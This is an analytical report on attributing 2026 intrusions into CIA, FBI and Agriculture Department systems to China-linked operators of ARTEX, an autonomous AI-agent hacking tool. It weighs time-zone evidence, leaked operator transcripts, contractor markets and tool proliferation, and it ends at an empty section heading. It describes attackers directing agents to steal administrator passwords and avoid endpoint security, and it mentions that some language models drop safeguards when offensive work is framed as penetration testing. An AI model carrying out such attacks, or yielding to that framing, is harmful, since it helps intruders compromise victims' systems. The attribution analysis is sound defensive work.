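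Microsoft's reasons for naming Storm-0940 had little to do with ARTEX. An internet address that ConnectWise shared on 16 October matched the machine behind the failed password campaign, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). The hackers also added their own credentials to existing applications, a method the group had used for years. Neither clue depends on knowing that the hackers used ARTEX. But the attribution does depend on Microsoft's earlier decision that the machine belonged to Storm-0940, and neither IntelFusions nor Kapko explains how the company made it. Microsoft presented its conclusion as a judgement rather than proof, writing that it "assesses" Storm-0940 was responsible, in a passage quoted by Burke (2026) in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*.

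The other detailed case comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, whose *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks by a China-based group that the firm calls Vapor Panda. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX controller, the server that directs the agents, against more than 200 organisations. Its targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American defence and semiconductor companies. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds that they included intelligence bodies in one European country.

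CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at only nine organisations, where the group installed BloodAlchemy, a program that lets intruders return. The group also tried passwords or scanned for credentials at at least 12 others. The published accounts describe only targeting for the remaining 180 or so.

The evidence about the operator is unusually good because the controller sometimes exposed its files. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, with times in China Standard Time, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a mail server's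 directory. The operator clearly had material from earlier thefts or leaks, which someone who had just downloaded ARTEX would not have.

Language and time settings are imperfect evidence, because many people outside China write Chinese and anyone can change a computer's clock. The transcripts, malware and stolen material are more persuasive together than any one of them alone. But as of 3 November, Bot Mutiny knew of no government or victim that had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

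The FBI's FLASH alert lists several of Vapor Panda's methods, including forging an administrator token from keys that nobody had replaced and searching for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. ARTEX did not require either step. They reflect the keys one operator had and the security software it wanted to avoid. An intrusion that closely matches the FBI's list might therefore resemble Vapor Panda's work in particular, and investigators need to distinguish the group's habits from the way ARTEX works.

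### A correction to the ConnectWise figure

According to the FBI's copy of the FLASH, the ConnectWise hackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. The reprints instead describe "attempted sign-ins", which is probably right. The local news site Salina Post had published that wording by 19 November.

Both versions appear to go back to Microsoft. On 21 October, Kapko quoted the company as writing that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants" (a tenant is one customer's Microsoft 365 environment). "Reach" could mean either attempted sign-ins or actual access. Microsoft edited its post early the next day, and on 23 October EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) gave the figure as attempted sign-ins. Faisal uses the same wording for Microsoft's November report. The FBI may have read "reach" as access and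 later corrected the alert, since a local news site has little reason to rewrite a technical sentence.

Microsoft found activity after sign-in at multiple customers. In some cases the agents searched directories, changed privileged roles and altered credentials in ways that could let them return. But Microsoft did not say how many customers the hackers had compromised, and it warned that a successful sign-in does not mean they took any data.

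The widely quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute has a similar problem. Kapko reports it as the peak of the earlier password campaign, in which every attempt failed, but also quotes Microsoft applying it to the 2,250 tenants. A reader who took both figures at face value would imagine thousands of break-ins at that speed and greatly overestimate how much of ARTEX's success came from a Chinese group.

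### North Korean groups, criminals and unknown users

Microsoft's November list also includes Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, two groups linked to North Korea. Faisal writes that they have a record of cryptocurrency theft and espionage. A North Korean intelligence service could also want to know what American analysts are looking at, so the alternatives to a Chinese spy include a North Korean spy as well as a thief.

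The sixth group, Storm-3358, is after money. It began using ARTEX against financial firms in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). Faisal calls it "Chinese-nexus", which may be correct even though the group is criminal. But the headline above his description is about state hackers, so readers could easily mistake the group for part of the government.

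The first widely reported ARTEX attacks were also thefts. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026) describes a campaign that took data from South Korean financial institutions. The hacker broke into a loan-inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The FBI says the campaign exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

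This operator, too, had left directories open to the internet. According to IntelFusions, Seongsu Park of the security firm Zscaler examined the operator's instructions to the AI tools from between 4 August and 4 October. They mentioned targets in 19 countries and territories. The operator spoke Chinese and wanted money. Researchers had the instructions, the operator's working files and the tool, but still did not know the operator's name.

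In another case, there is not even a language clue to the attacker's origin. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that looks for security flaws and warns the owners of affected systems, reportedly identified ARTEX as the tool used in a September attack on its own network. Bot Mutiny, relying on another outlet's report, says the attacker went from first access to full control in 12 minutes. The institute attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously, but that does not identify who launched the agent.

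The security firm VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a case that could be mistaken for ARTEX use. One operator ran 66 AI-driven operations against governments and companies, and gained at least some access in 48 of them, including full control of six systems. The operator's platform ran on Cairn, a separate open-source program, so these figures are not evidence of who uses ARTEX. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that other attackers have used Cairn against semiconductor, defence and civil-society organisations.

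The targets in this case included Indonesia's State Intelligence Agency and Vietnam's defence ministry, which look like the targets of a foreign spy service. VULONE nevertheless concluded that the operator was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and found no evidence of a state sponsor. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes another campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, who used a third program, CyberStrikeAI, against schools and universities. ARTEX is therefore only one of several AI tools that Chinese-speaking hackers are using.

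### The known users compared

A dash in the table means the accounts cited here do not give the information. The last row is for comparison, because that operator used Cairn.

| User | Source | Dates in 2026 | Targets | Confirmed break-ins | Basis for naming or describing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Microsoft, Kapko | From September | Hundreds of organisations; attempted sign-ins to 2,250+ ConnectWise customers | Multiple customers, no total | Address matching an earlier campaign; familiar methods |
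| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike, Zorz | 11 days from 17 October | 200+ organisations | Nine | Transcripts in Chinese, among other evidence |
| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon | Microsoft, Greig | By 25 November | – | – | – |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Microsoft, Faisal | By 25 November | – | – | – |
| Storm-3358 | Microsoft | From October | Financial firms | – | – |
| Unnamed thief in South Korea | CrowdStrike, IntelFusions, TechRadar | August to October | Targets in 19 countries and territories | At least two South Korean firms | Exposed files and instructions; no name |
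| Unknown attacker of the Dutch institute | Bot Mutiny | September | One organisation | One | No operator named |
| VULONE's operator (Cairn) | VULONE | 24 September to 14 October | 66 operations | 48 with some access | Exposed server with Chinese comments; no name |

VULONE says its operator ran the 66 operations "over sixteen days", but the dates it gives cover three weeks. Sixteen days is roughly how long the server's files were open to the public.

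The success rates are not comparable either. VULONE counted an operation as successful if the operator could run commands on a system, or had at least planted a program to run them. CrowdStrike counted organisations where it had confirmed what the hackers did after entry. VULONE also had the operator's own records, which would include successes the victims never noticed. Vapor Panda may have entered many more than nine organisations.

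Some rows could describe the same people, because each security firm uses its own names for the groups it tracks. But Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are probably different groups, since CrowdStrike says their campaigns were separate and Microsoft knows of no other firm's name for Storm-0940.

It is less clear whether Vapor Panda and Salt Typhoon are separate groups. According to The Hacker News, Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that the security firm Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. An overlap usually means that researchers have seen some of the same malware, servers or victims, not necessarily that the groups are identical. Both Vapor Panda and Salt Typhoon have attacked telecoms companies and governments. Microsoft and CrowdStrike could be reporting partly the same activity, in which case the table counts one Chinese espionage group twice.

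Storm-3358 and the South Korean thief could also be the same operator, since both attacked financial firms for money. Microsoft dates Storm-3358's campaign from October, two months after the thief's earliest known instructions. This gap suggests two operators, but Microsoft may have noticed the activity late. IntelFusions notes that Microsoft has not linked the thief to Storm-0940.

### The case that ARTEX points to China

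Chinese-speaking hackers were among the first to use ARTEX. The instructions that Zscaler examined begin on 4 August, within about two weeks of the tool's release. Storm-0940 was using it by September and Vapor Panda by mid-October. The North Korean groups first appear in Microsoft's late-November report, although they could have started using it earlier. CrowdStrike concluded in October that ARTEX seemed to be becoming more popular among China-linked groups.

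A plausible reason for this head start is the developer's earlier program, ScopeSentry, which maps networks and finds weaknesses and, according to TechRadar, is widely used in China. ARTEX adds AI agents to that kind of work. Hackers who already used ScopeSentry would have heard of ARTEX sooner, understood it more quickly and trusted its author more than other hackers would.

The use of ARTEX points to China more strongly when the target is a government. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, both China-linked, attacked government bodies. Faisal mentions an ARTEX campaign against the European Commission but does not say who was behind it. Among the ARTEX users in the table, the known criminals targeted financial firms, and there are no details of the North Koreans' targets. The published cases therefore make a China-linked group the natural first suspect if someone uses ARTEX against a foreign ministry.

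The criminals who use ARTEX also give some support to the link with China. The officials who spoke to the Times used the term "China-affiliated", which is loose enough to cover a Chinese freelancer, so a Chinese thief using the tool supports their claim as much as a Chinese spy would. The known users of ARTEX therefore point to a China-linked operator considerably more than to a Chinese government operation.

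### The case that it does not

This evidence covers only the users whom researchers have found. The security firm Censys counted 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles, fewer than the 1,600 in the FBI's alert. About 650 of them belonged to two batches of identically configured servers, which left roughly 815 separate installations. Censys said that some of the consoles were not malicious, although TechRadar's article begins by calling them all malicious. Censys also found common attack tools such as Cobalt Strike or vshell on 155 of the machines.

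The relevant figure is the share of China-linked groups among attackers who use ARTEX, since legitimate testers are not suspects. No one has published an estimate. The 155 machines are a poor basis for estimating it because testers also use Cobalt Strike and one group can run many servers. But the table lists at most nine ARTEX users, so if even half of the machines belonged to different attackers, most of the attackers would be unknown.

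The known ARTEX users are not a random sample. Researchers could describe Vapor Panda and the South Korean thief in detail because both had left their files in open directories. Censys found 32 such directories on ARTEX machines. An operator who secured the server properly, whether in Russia, Iran or China, would be much less likely to appear in the table. Microsoft said in October that hackers from various regions were using ARTEX, according to Kapko, and the FBI also refers to a variety of users. Neither description suggests that only Chinese hackers have the tool.

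Timing further weakens the case for attributing the breach to China, because early adoption by Chinese groups is much weaker evidence about an intrusion in November than about one in August. In August, few people had ARTEX, and an early adopter was quite likely to belong to the Chinese-speaking community around its developer. If Fox News's sources were right, the CIA breach happened in the week of 16 November, almost four months after the release. By then the developer had withdrawn the original code and others had spread it widely. Faisal cites the research firm Infrawatch's count of more than 130 variants, and Censys found translated copies. Hackers could also have learned that the tool worked from the FBI's alert, issued just before that week.

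Greig reports that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of ARTEX, and its customers may well be mostly Chinese. If investigators found that version on a server connected with the CIA breach, they would have better grounds for suspecting a Chinese operator than if they had found just any version. The seller might also have a list of buyers. The press accounts mention no such finding.

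US intelligence agencies may also know far more about ARTEX's users than the public does. If they had watched ARTEX servers for months, they might know that a few Chinese groups carried out nearly all the serious attacks. That would justify much more confidence than the published cases do. But the tool's value as evidence would then depend on those secret observations, which outsiders could not check from the officials' mention of ARTEX.

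On the public evidence, the use of ARTEX in an attack makes a China-linked operator somewhat more likely, and more so for an attack on a government than for a bank theft. The operator could still be a North Korean or criminal group, and the use of ARTEX does not show whether it is Storm-0940, Vapor Panda or Salt Typhoon.

### The developer and the language models

A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, but that does not show that the people who use it are Chinese. TechRadar compares ARTEX's history with that of Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that hackers also adopted. An American developer created Cobalt Strike, but investigators who find it on a server do not suspect Americans for that reason.

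In November the Chinese security firm ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX, according to Faisal. If the claim is true, a company was behind what had looked like one engineer's project, but that does not make the company responsible for someone else's attack. The developer's background matters mainly because it helps explain who heard of the program first, so treating it as a separate clue would count the same evidence twice.

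Most attackers run ARTEX with Chinese language models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common on attackers' installations. It attributed their popularity to their ability, their fairly low cost and their lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Attackers outside China would have the same reasons to choose them.

In the known cases, the choice of model does little to distinguish one operator from another. Vapor Panda mainly used DeepSeek, together with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The South Korean thief also relied on DeepSeek, but used the American products Claude Code, Codex and Grok as well. Investigators who inferred the thief's nationality from those American products would have reached the wrong answer, and inferring that an operator is Chinese from the use of Chinese models relies on the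 same reasoning.

The account used to access a model can be much more useful for identifying an attacker than the model's country of origin. VULONE considered the billing and identity records for its operator's AI accounts the best way to learn the operator's name. Those records show who paid, or at least which stolen card or false identity the operator used. US investigators can demand them from an American company far more easily than from a Chinese one, and a hacker who runs a downloadable model on a private server needs no such account. Anyone planning to break into a US intelligence agency, wherever they came from, would therefore have good reason to avoid an American provider.

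## The rented server, the choice of targets and the other breaches

The use of ARTEX does not rule out North Korean groups or criminals. Officials said they also relied on forensic details and the choice of targets. They have not made the forensic details public, but the security firm SpyCloud gave the Times its research on a server connected with the hackers. Officials suspect China-linked hackers in this breach and in those of the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

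### SpyCloud's server

Constantin reports that Texas-based SpyCloud shared research with the Times from a server that the hackers appeared to rent. According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026), activity on the server matched working hours in China. SpyCloud does not seem to have published the research, so outsiders cannot check its timestamps or method.

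SpyCloud's *State Secrets for Sale* (2025) dealt with leaks from China's hack-for-hire industry, the private companies that break into computers for clients. This earlier work should help the firm recognise a Chinese operator, but it could also lead its researchers to think of China first.

Constantin writes that SpyCloud reached its conclusion with high confidence, but a private company does not have to use that phrase as ODNI defines it. High confidence about the server would also not amount to high confidence about the CIA breach. For that, an investigator has to establish that the server took part in the breach, that the activity came from the intruders rather than another customer, and that the intruders were in China. Both accounts say only that the hackers "appeared" to rent the server, so even their connection to it is an inference. If the server attacked only the Agriculture Department,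 it would help identify the CIA's intruders only if the same people carried out both breaches.

A rented server can give investigators a lead that a hijacked device cannot, because the hosting company may have a customer name, a payment record and the addresses from which the customer logged in. The owner of a hijacked camera or router usually knows nothing about the hackers. Chinese operations have used hijacked devices on a large scale, including in a campaign that ran for years against federal agencies and important industries (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Hackers can rent servers with stolen cards or false names, but they then have to avoid mistakes every time they pay or log in. If US investigators have obtained the hosting company's records, these could be among the forensic details that officials mentioned.

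### Working hours and time zones

Activity times can suggest where hackers live because most people work by day and sleep at night. An analyst converts the timestamps to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and looks for places where the busy hours match an ordinary working day. China's single official time zone is eight hours ahead of UTC, so a server that is busy from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays and quiet otherwise fits a Chinese office day of 09:00 to 18:00.

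| Place | Local time at 01:00–10:00 UTC in November |
|---|---|
| China, Taiwan, Singapore, Western Australia | 09:00–18:00 |
| Cambodia | 08:00–17:00 |
| North and South Korea | 10:00–19:00 |
| Moscow | 04:00–13:00 |
| Washington | 20:00–05:00 |

The countries one hour away from China matter more than those in the same time zone. Two North Korean groups have used ARTEX, and according to YAC News, one of the criminal gangs Microsoft has seen using it is based in Cambodia. When it is nine in the morning in China, it is ten in North Korea and eight in Cambodia, and both are normal times to start work. Colleagues in one office can easily start an hour apart, so an analyst would need many days of activity, and probably some knowledge of the group's habits, to tell these countries apart.

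Suppose, using invented figures, that this pattern appears on 70 per cent of servers run from China, 50 per cent of those run from North Korea or Cambodia and 10 per cent of those run from western Russia. Finding it would multiply the odds that a server was run from China rather than western Russia by seven, but the odds of China rather than North Korea by only 1.4. The use of ARTEX doesn't rule out North Korean groups either. Together, the two clues would give an investigator more reason to doubt that the attacker was Russian, but the investigator could still choose the wrong East Asian suspect.

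Holidays can help distinguish between places in the same time zone. China's National Day holiday begins on 1 October and lasts about a week, while most offices in Singapore stay open. If the server was silent that week but busy in the weeks around it, that would suggest that the hackers were in mainland China. The breaches came to light in November, when China has no public holidays, so this test would work only if the hackers had been using the server since before the October holiday.

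As the last row of the table suggests, hackers from any country might prefer to attack during Chinese office hours, because it is then night in Washington and fewer defenders are at work. The security firm Darktrace described a case from August 2022 in which an intruder attacked a logistics company outside business hours to avoid its security staff. The intruder wanted to use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, not to spy.

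### What changes when AI agents do the work

ARTEX makes activity times harder to interpret. According to the FBI, the tool's agents need little human involvement after the user sets an objective. An operator in Shanghai could type an instruction at 17:30 and leave the agents attacking targets until 03:00. Most of the server's traffic would then fall outside Chinese office hours.

If the agents always had enough work to run day and night, about 37.5 per cent of their traffic would fall between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC wherever the operator lived, because nine hours is 37.5 per cent of a day. The useful timestamps are those of a person's actions, such as logging in to the console, giving an order or changing a failed plan. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda's controller included such orders.

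To judge SpyCloud's finding, an outsider would need to know whether the firm timed human commands or all the traffic. Traffic could still follow office hours if the agents finished each task quickly and then waited for a person to assign the next. This is quite possible, because the FBI knows of intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. Traffic could also follow office hours if someone scheduled the agents to start at 01:00 UTC, which anyone can do from any country.

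Automation also leaves an analyst with fewer human actions to study. A hacker working by hand may type hundreds of commands in a day, but an ARTEX user may give only a handful of orders. Suppose an analyst finds 20 orders, all between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC. If the operator gave them all in one afternoon, they show only when one work session took place, and a session at a random hour would have a 37.5 per cent chance of falling in that period. Sessions on ten separate days would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of ten random times all falling in that period is 0.375¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 18,000. Even then, the analyst would have ruled out only coincidence, and the operator could still be in Singapore or be avoiding the defenders' working day.

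### Who would want the intelligence system's contents

A Chinese intelligence service would have good reasons to break into the system. It could learn what interests American analysts and which public sources they use to follow China. If analysts were tracking a shipyard through trade records and one supplier's satellite images, for example, Chinese officials could restrict the records or hide the work when the satellite passed over. YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026) reports that, according to two people, information from other government agencies was also believed to have been exposed. The CIA has not described what the system held.

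Such a target would fit with earlier breaches that US authorities have linked to China. On 17 February 2026, the FBI noticed unusual log activity on an internal network that held information on domestic surveillance orders. Investigators believed that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government were responsible, though the inquiry was at an early stage, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Standard's *US suspects China in breach of FBI surveillance network*. In August, US authorities accused a private Chinese company of hacking agencies across the federal government and selling what it stole to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

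In the August case, Semafor named the Senate and the Federal Reserve among the bodies the hackers had entered. YAC News reports that the Justice Department later corrected its announcement to say that the company's tools had targeted both but had not breached them.

Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told the Times that China's security services have a long target list that includes well-defended agencies. He said they are also "often some of the first hackers to deploy" better tools. Both observations make a Chinese operation plausible, but the choice of targets is weak evidence of Chinese involvement because almost any federal agency could be on such a long list.

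Analysts sometimes cite an attack's timing, as well as its targets, as evidence of who was behind it. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February on a hacking group, some of whose actions coincided with events particularly important to the Chinese government. The CIA breach came to light in the same month as a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, which IANS mentions. A Chinese intelligence service would certainly have wanted to know beforehand what American analysts were thinking, but so would several other governments. The reports also give different dates for the intrusion, and in most months an analyst could find some event that mattered to Beijing.

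Russia, Iran and North Korea would value the system for much the same reasons as China. A thief might want the commercial data sets, some of which contain revealing personal information that could be sold or used for blackmail. Other hackers attack security agencies mainly for attention. In September the criminal group ShinyHunters defaced the FBI's jobs site and claimed to have exposed almost all of the bureau's agents (Kapko, 2026, *ShinyHunters claims attack on FBI exposes almost all agents*). A few days later, *ShinyHunters trades financial extortion for a reckless war of ego* (Kapko, 2026) explained that the group wanted the FBI to retract an advisory. Such hackers usually announce their attacks, so a quiet theft from the CIA would suit a spy better.

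The argument also assumes that the hackers chose the system. Suppose an operator tries 5,000 organisations of every kind and gets into a spy agency, a police database and a farm-payment system. Those three breaches alone would look like a campaign against the US government, even though the operator had no particular interest in the government. The full list of attempted targets would be much better evidence, and an ARTEX server might well contain it. A list made up mostly of foreign ministries and intelligence agencies would point strongly to espionage.

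### The FBI and Agriculture Department breaches

The other two systems are quite different from the CIA's. The FBI set up the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) in 1967, and it now connects police and justice agencies in every US state. According to YAC News, it includes fingerprint records, and officers use it to look up outstanding warrants, wanted and missing people, protection orders and criminal histories. An intelligence service could search it for exiles it wanted to find, or for its own agents, to see whether American police were looking for them. A criminal organisation could search it for its members and for witnesses.

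CNN reported on 20 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of the database. By 4 December the FBI had made no public statement about the NCIC, according to YAC News.

According to a Times report that The Straits Times reprinted, an employee said the Agriculture Department discovered its incident in the week of 16 November. On 20 November the department said a cyber threat had forced its farm-payment applications offline. The outage does not show that the hackers wanted to do damage. They may have disabled the applications, but defenders often shut systems down themselves to contain an intrusion.

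| System | How it came to light | Reported effect | Officials' view that China-linked hackers were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and ODNI intelligence system | Times report, 24 November | Exposure of some unclassified information | Quite confident |
| FBI's NCIC | CNN report, 20 November | Apparent breach; extent unclear | Likely |
| Agriculture Department | Department statement, 20 November | Farm-payment applications offline | Likely, according to some officials and experts |

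The Agriculture Department fits the argument from targets least well of the three. A foreign government might learn things about American farming from its payment records that would be useful in trade talks. But a system that sends money to farmers is also an obvious target for a thief, and the reported effects don't show whether the hackers wanted information or money.

### The outages that were not attacks

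These breaches came to light during a run of technical failures, and a reader could easily attribute them all to one large attack. Microsoft 365 failed first, on Thursday 12 November, according to Stanton. The nationwide halt to flights followed on Friday, and customers of several large banks had problems on Monday. On Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said scheduled maintenance had disrupted some of its internal systems.

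Microsoft blamed a technical issue, and the aviation authorities traced the halt to faulty network equipment. The Straits Times refers to router maintenance in the aviation case and reports that the NSA's internal classified network was down for days. Officials said neither failure resulted from a cyberattack.

The NSA outage is the easiest incident to mistake for an attack, because it affected an intelligence agency in about the same week as the CIA breach. Counting it as one would mean the hackers had hit a classified target, which would make it seem much more likely that a capable state was responsible.

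AI may still have played some part in both the outages and the hacks. US officials told the Times that AI was in some cases finding software flaws that needed quick repairs. Hurried repairs can cause outages, and hackers can exploit the same flaws on machines not yet repaired.

One real attack took place during the outages. On 16 November hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a service that helps companies improve their websites, to insert malicious code into sites belonging to at least 178 organisations. Stanton found no evidence that ARTEX was involved. With that many incidents in a few days, some were bound to coincide by chance.

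### One campaign or several

"One campaign" could mean that the same people broke into all three government systems, or that separate teams working for the same sponsor did. The first would be more useful for attribution, because evidence identifying the hackers in one breach would identify them in all three.

The first argument for a single campaign is that hackers reportedly used ARTEX in each breach. All three victims were also federal bodies, and the breaches came to light between 16 and 24 November. One team could easily have carried them out, since Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations from a single controller. If Fox News's sources were right that hackers breached the CIA, ODNI and the FBI on the same day, that would further strengthen the link between the FBI breach and those at the two intelligence agencies.

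Copies of ARTEX are easy to get, so two intruders who use it may be unconnected, which weakens the shared tool as evidence of a link between the breaches. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Whoever planted it might have been able to take over other people's ARTEX servers. If so, even a shared server would not prove that the same person ordered each attack.

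The dates also need care, because most are dates of discovery or publication. YAC News's November article says that the intrusions came to light within eight days, but its summary for search engines says that hackers "reached" the systems in that time. Discovery can come months after a break-in. The same article reports that the Pentagon's personnel data centre found a flaw in a file-sharing system on 16 July 2026, and that unauthorised users had been inside since October 2025.

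The FBI's alert may have produced some of the clustering. On 13 November the bureau told every federal security team how to recognize ARTEX. If several teams searched their logs the following week, they could have found intrusions that unrelated hackers had carried out at different times.

Whether three breaches in a week are surprising also depends on how common such breaches are. If unrelated hackers using ARTEX broke into federal systems three times a week on average, a given week would bring three or more intrusions about 58 per cent of the time, assuming the intrusions were independent and followed a Poisson distribution. If the average were one every two weeks, three or more in a week would happen by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time, and a common cause would be far more likely. CISA has not said how many of the incidents it handled were at federal agencies, so outsiders cannot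 tell which rate is closer to the truth.

The officials' wording suggests that they had not firmly established a single campaign. If they were sure that the same people had breached all three systems, they should have been about equally confident that China-linked hackers were responsible for each breach. They were more confident about the intelligence system, so they probably had some evidence specific to it. This slightly strengthens the attribution of the CIA breach, because the officials were then not relying entirely on a resemblance between the three cases.

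Investigators could tie the three breaches to one campaign with more specific evidence, such as the same server address in all three sets of logs, the same unusual version of ARTEX, or a password stolen in one breach and used in another. Without such evidence, the case for one campaign rests on the use of a widely available tool and on how close together the breaches were, which the FBI's alert might partly explain.

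### Speed, stealth and Chinese habits

Officials attributed the number of simultaneous break-ins, which was unusual for Chinese operators, to the hackers' use of AI. But Chinese hackers were already using automation on a large scale. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), published on 8 October by the FBI and partner agencies from several countries, describes hackers who combined scanning programs and large networks of hijacked devices with manual hacking to steal data from organisations around the world. The November attacks would then be unusual for how many succeeded at about the same time, which a better tool could explain.

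Criminals can also use AI agents to automate break-ins. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* on a campaign in which AI agents also planted code on shopping sites to copy customers' card details. The number of break-ins shows that hackers had effective automation, which is no longer a sign of a government's resources.

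The lack of stealth is harder to reconcile with some of the best-known Chinese operations. A program that is easy to detect is a strange choice for someone who wants to read an intelligence agency's searches for years. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, chief executive of the American offensive hacking company Twenty, told Nextgov that tools such as ARTEX are very fast but "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth".

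Other Chinese hackers have been much more patient. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group used the new network over three years against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The Record quotes researchers who call UNC3886, another China-linked group, "highly disciplined and stealthy". On style alone, an unknown criminal would be a better match for the November breaches than either group.

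But China has many hacking groups, and Vapor Panda has already shown that at least one of them will accept a noisy attack. A spy service might do so to protect its custom-built programs. When defenders discover one, they can look for it everywhere, and the service may lose access to other victims. Losing a copy of ARTEX would do the service almost no harm. A quick theft with a disposable tool could be a sensible choice against an unclassified system connected to the internet, especially if the hackers expected the agencies to close the security gap within days.

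## From China-linked hackers to the Chinese state

Even if officials are right that China-linked hackers broke into the intelligence system, the Chinese government might have ordered the break-in, bought the stolen material afterwards or known nothing about it. The hackers' servers and software rarely show who wanted a break-in, because the same hackers could use the same equipment for several clients.

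### Who the hackers might have worked for

The phrase "China-linked" covers at least five possibilities. The hackers might have been staff of the Ministry of State Security or of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They might have worked for a private contractor that one of those bodies had hired for the breach, or for one that broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. Or they might have acted for themselves, with no government client.

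| Possibility | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security staff | Named officers, or logins traced to a ministry office |
| PLA staff | Ties to a known military unit, like those Mandiant found for APT1 |
| Contractor working to order | A contract or message from before the break-in that asks for this system or its contents |
| Contractor selling what it steals | An offer or payment from after the break-in, with no earlier request |
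| Hackers acting for themselves | Extortion, boasting or a private sale, with no sign of a government buyer |

Dates are the best way to tell the two kinds of contractor apart. Suppose hackers entered the system on 17 November. If a ministry officer sent a message on 10 November asking for American analysts' search histories, that would show that the ministry wanted the intrusion. If the first message is a price list that the hackers sent on 25 November, the ministry may have learned of the break-in only when the hackers offered it the results.

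Some arrangements fall between the two. A ministry office could pay a company a monthly fee for anything the company can get from US agencies and never mention the CIA. Whether the Chinese government then "ordered" the breach depends on how specific an order has to be.

The contractor market makes it harder to link hackers to the Chinese state. An analyst quoted by Semafor said the number of Chinese companies offering specialised hacking services had "exploded" in the last decade. Hackers also sell one another access to networks they have already breached. A hacker could therefore have used ARTEX to get into the intelligence system and sold that access to a contractor, who then sold the system's contents to the ministry. Investigators might identify the hacker but miss the government's role, or find the purchase and wrongly assume the government had planned the break-in.

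### The Nanjing company

A case from August 2026 shows how much US authorities can publish when they do name a sponsor. On 26 August the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines, and QTRouter hid its users' locations. The department attributed both platforms to a group called QTFY, which worked for the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. The announcement included statements by the attorney general and the director of the FBI.

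The department relied on an affidavit, a sworn statement by an FBI agent. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, investigators had traced the addresses used in a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China. On the same day, the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), a US military cyber unit, published a 36-page advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), with downloadable lists of indicators. It also mentions an email account with the group's initials in its name, which received complaints about the attacks, including one from a healthcare organisation that wrote, "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong."

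That evidence concerns the operator. As evidence about the sponsor, the three agencies reported that the company had relationships with two units of the Ministry of State Security, one of which had earlier dealt with a firm associated with Salt Typhoon. They also reported that the company's hackers included former PLA members who used their old contacts to win contracts. Finally, the agencies found distinctive user agents from Chinese addresses, indicating that government personnel in four parts of China had used QTRouter themselves.

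This is much better evidence of a government connection than office hours or a Chinese keyboard, because it concerns the service's clients and users. It still doesn't show who wanted each attack. The advisory describes the company's business without reproducing any contracts or payment records, and its timeline of attacks doesn't match targets to clients. The Record reports that, according to the FBI, the group also had customers outside the Chinese government. So if investigators traced the CIA breach to a company like this one, they would still need evidence of who wanted that attack.

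Damon Rouse, a researcher at the security firm Lumen, described the operation to The Hacker News (2026) as a "digital quartermaster", a supplier of equipment to other hackers. Its customers included the ministry and the PLA. Traffic from such a shared network can identify the supplier without identifying the user. ARTEX creates the same difficulty at the operator level.

### The correction to the August announcement

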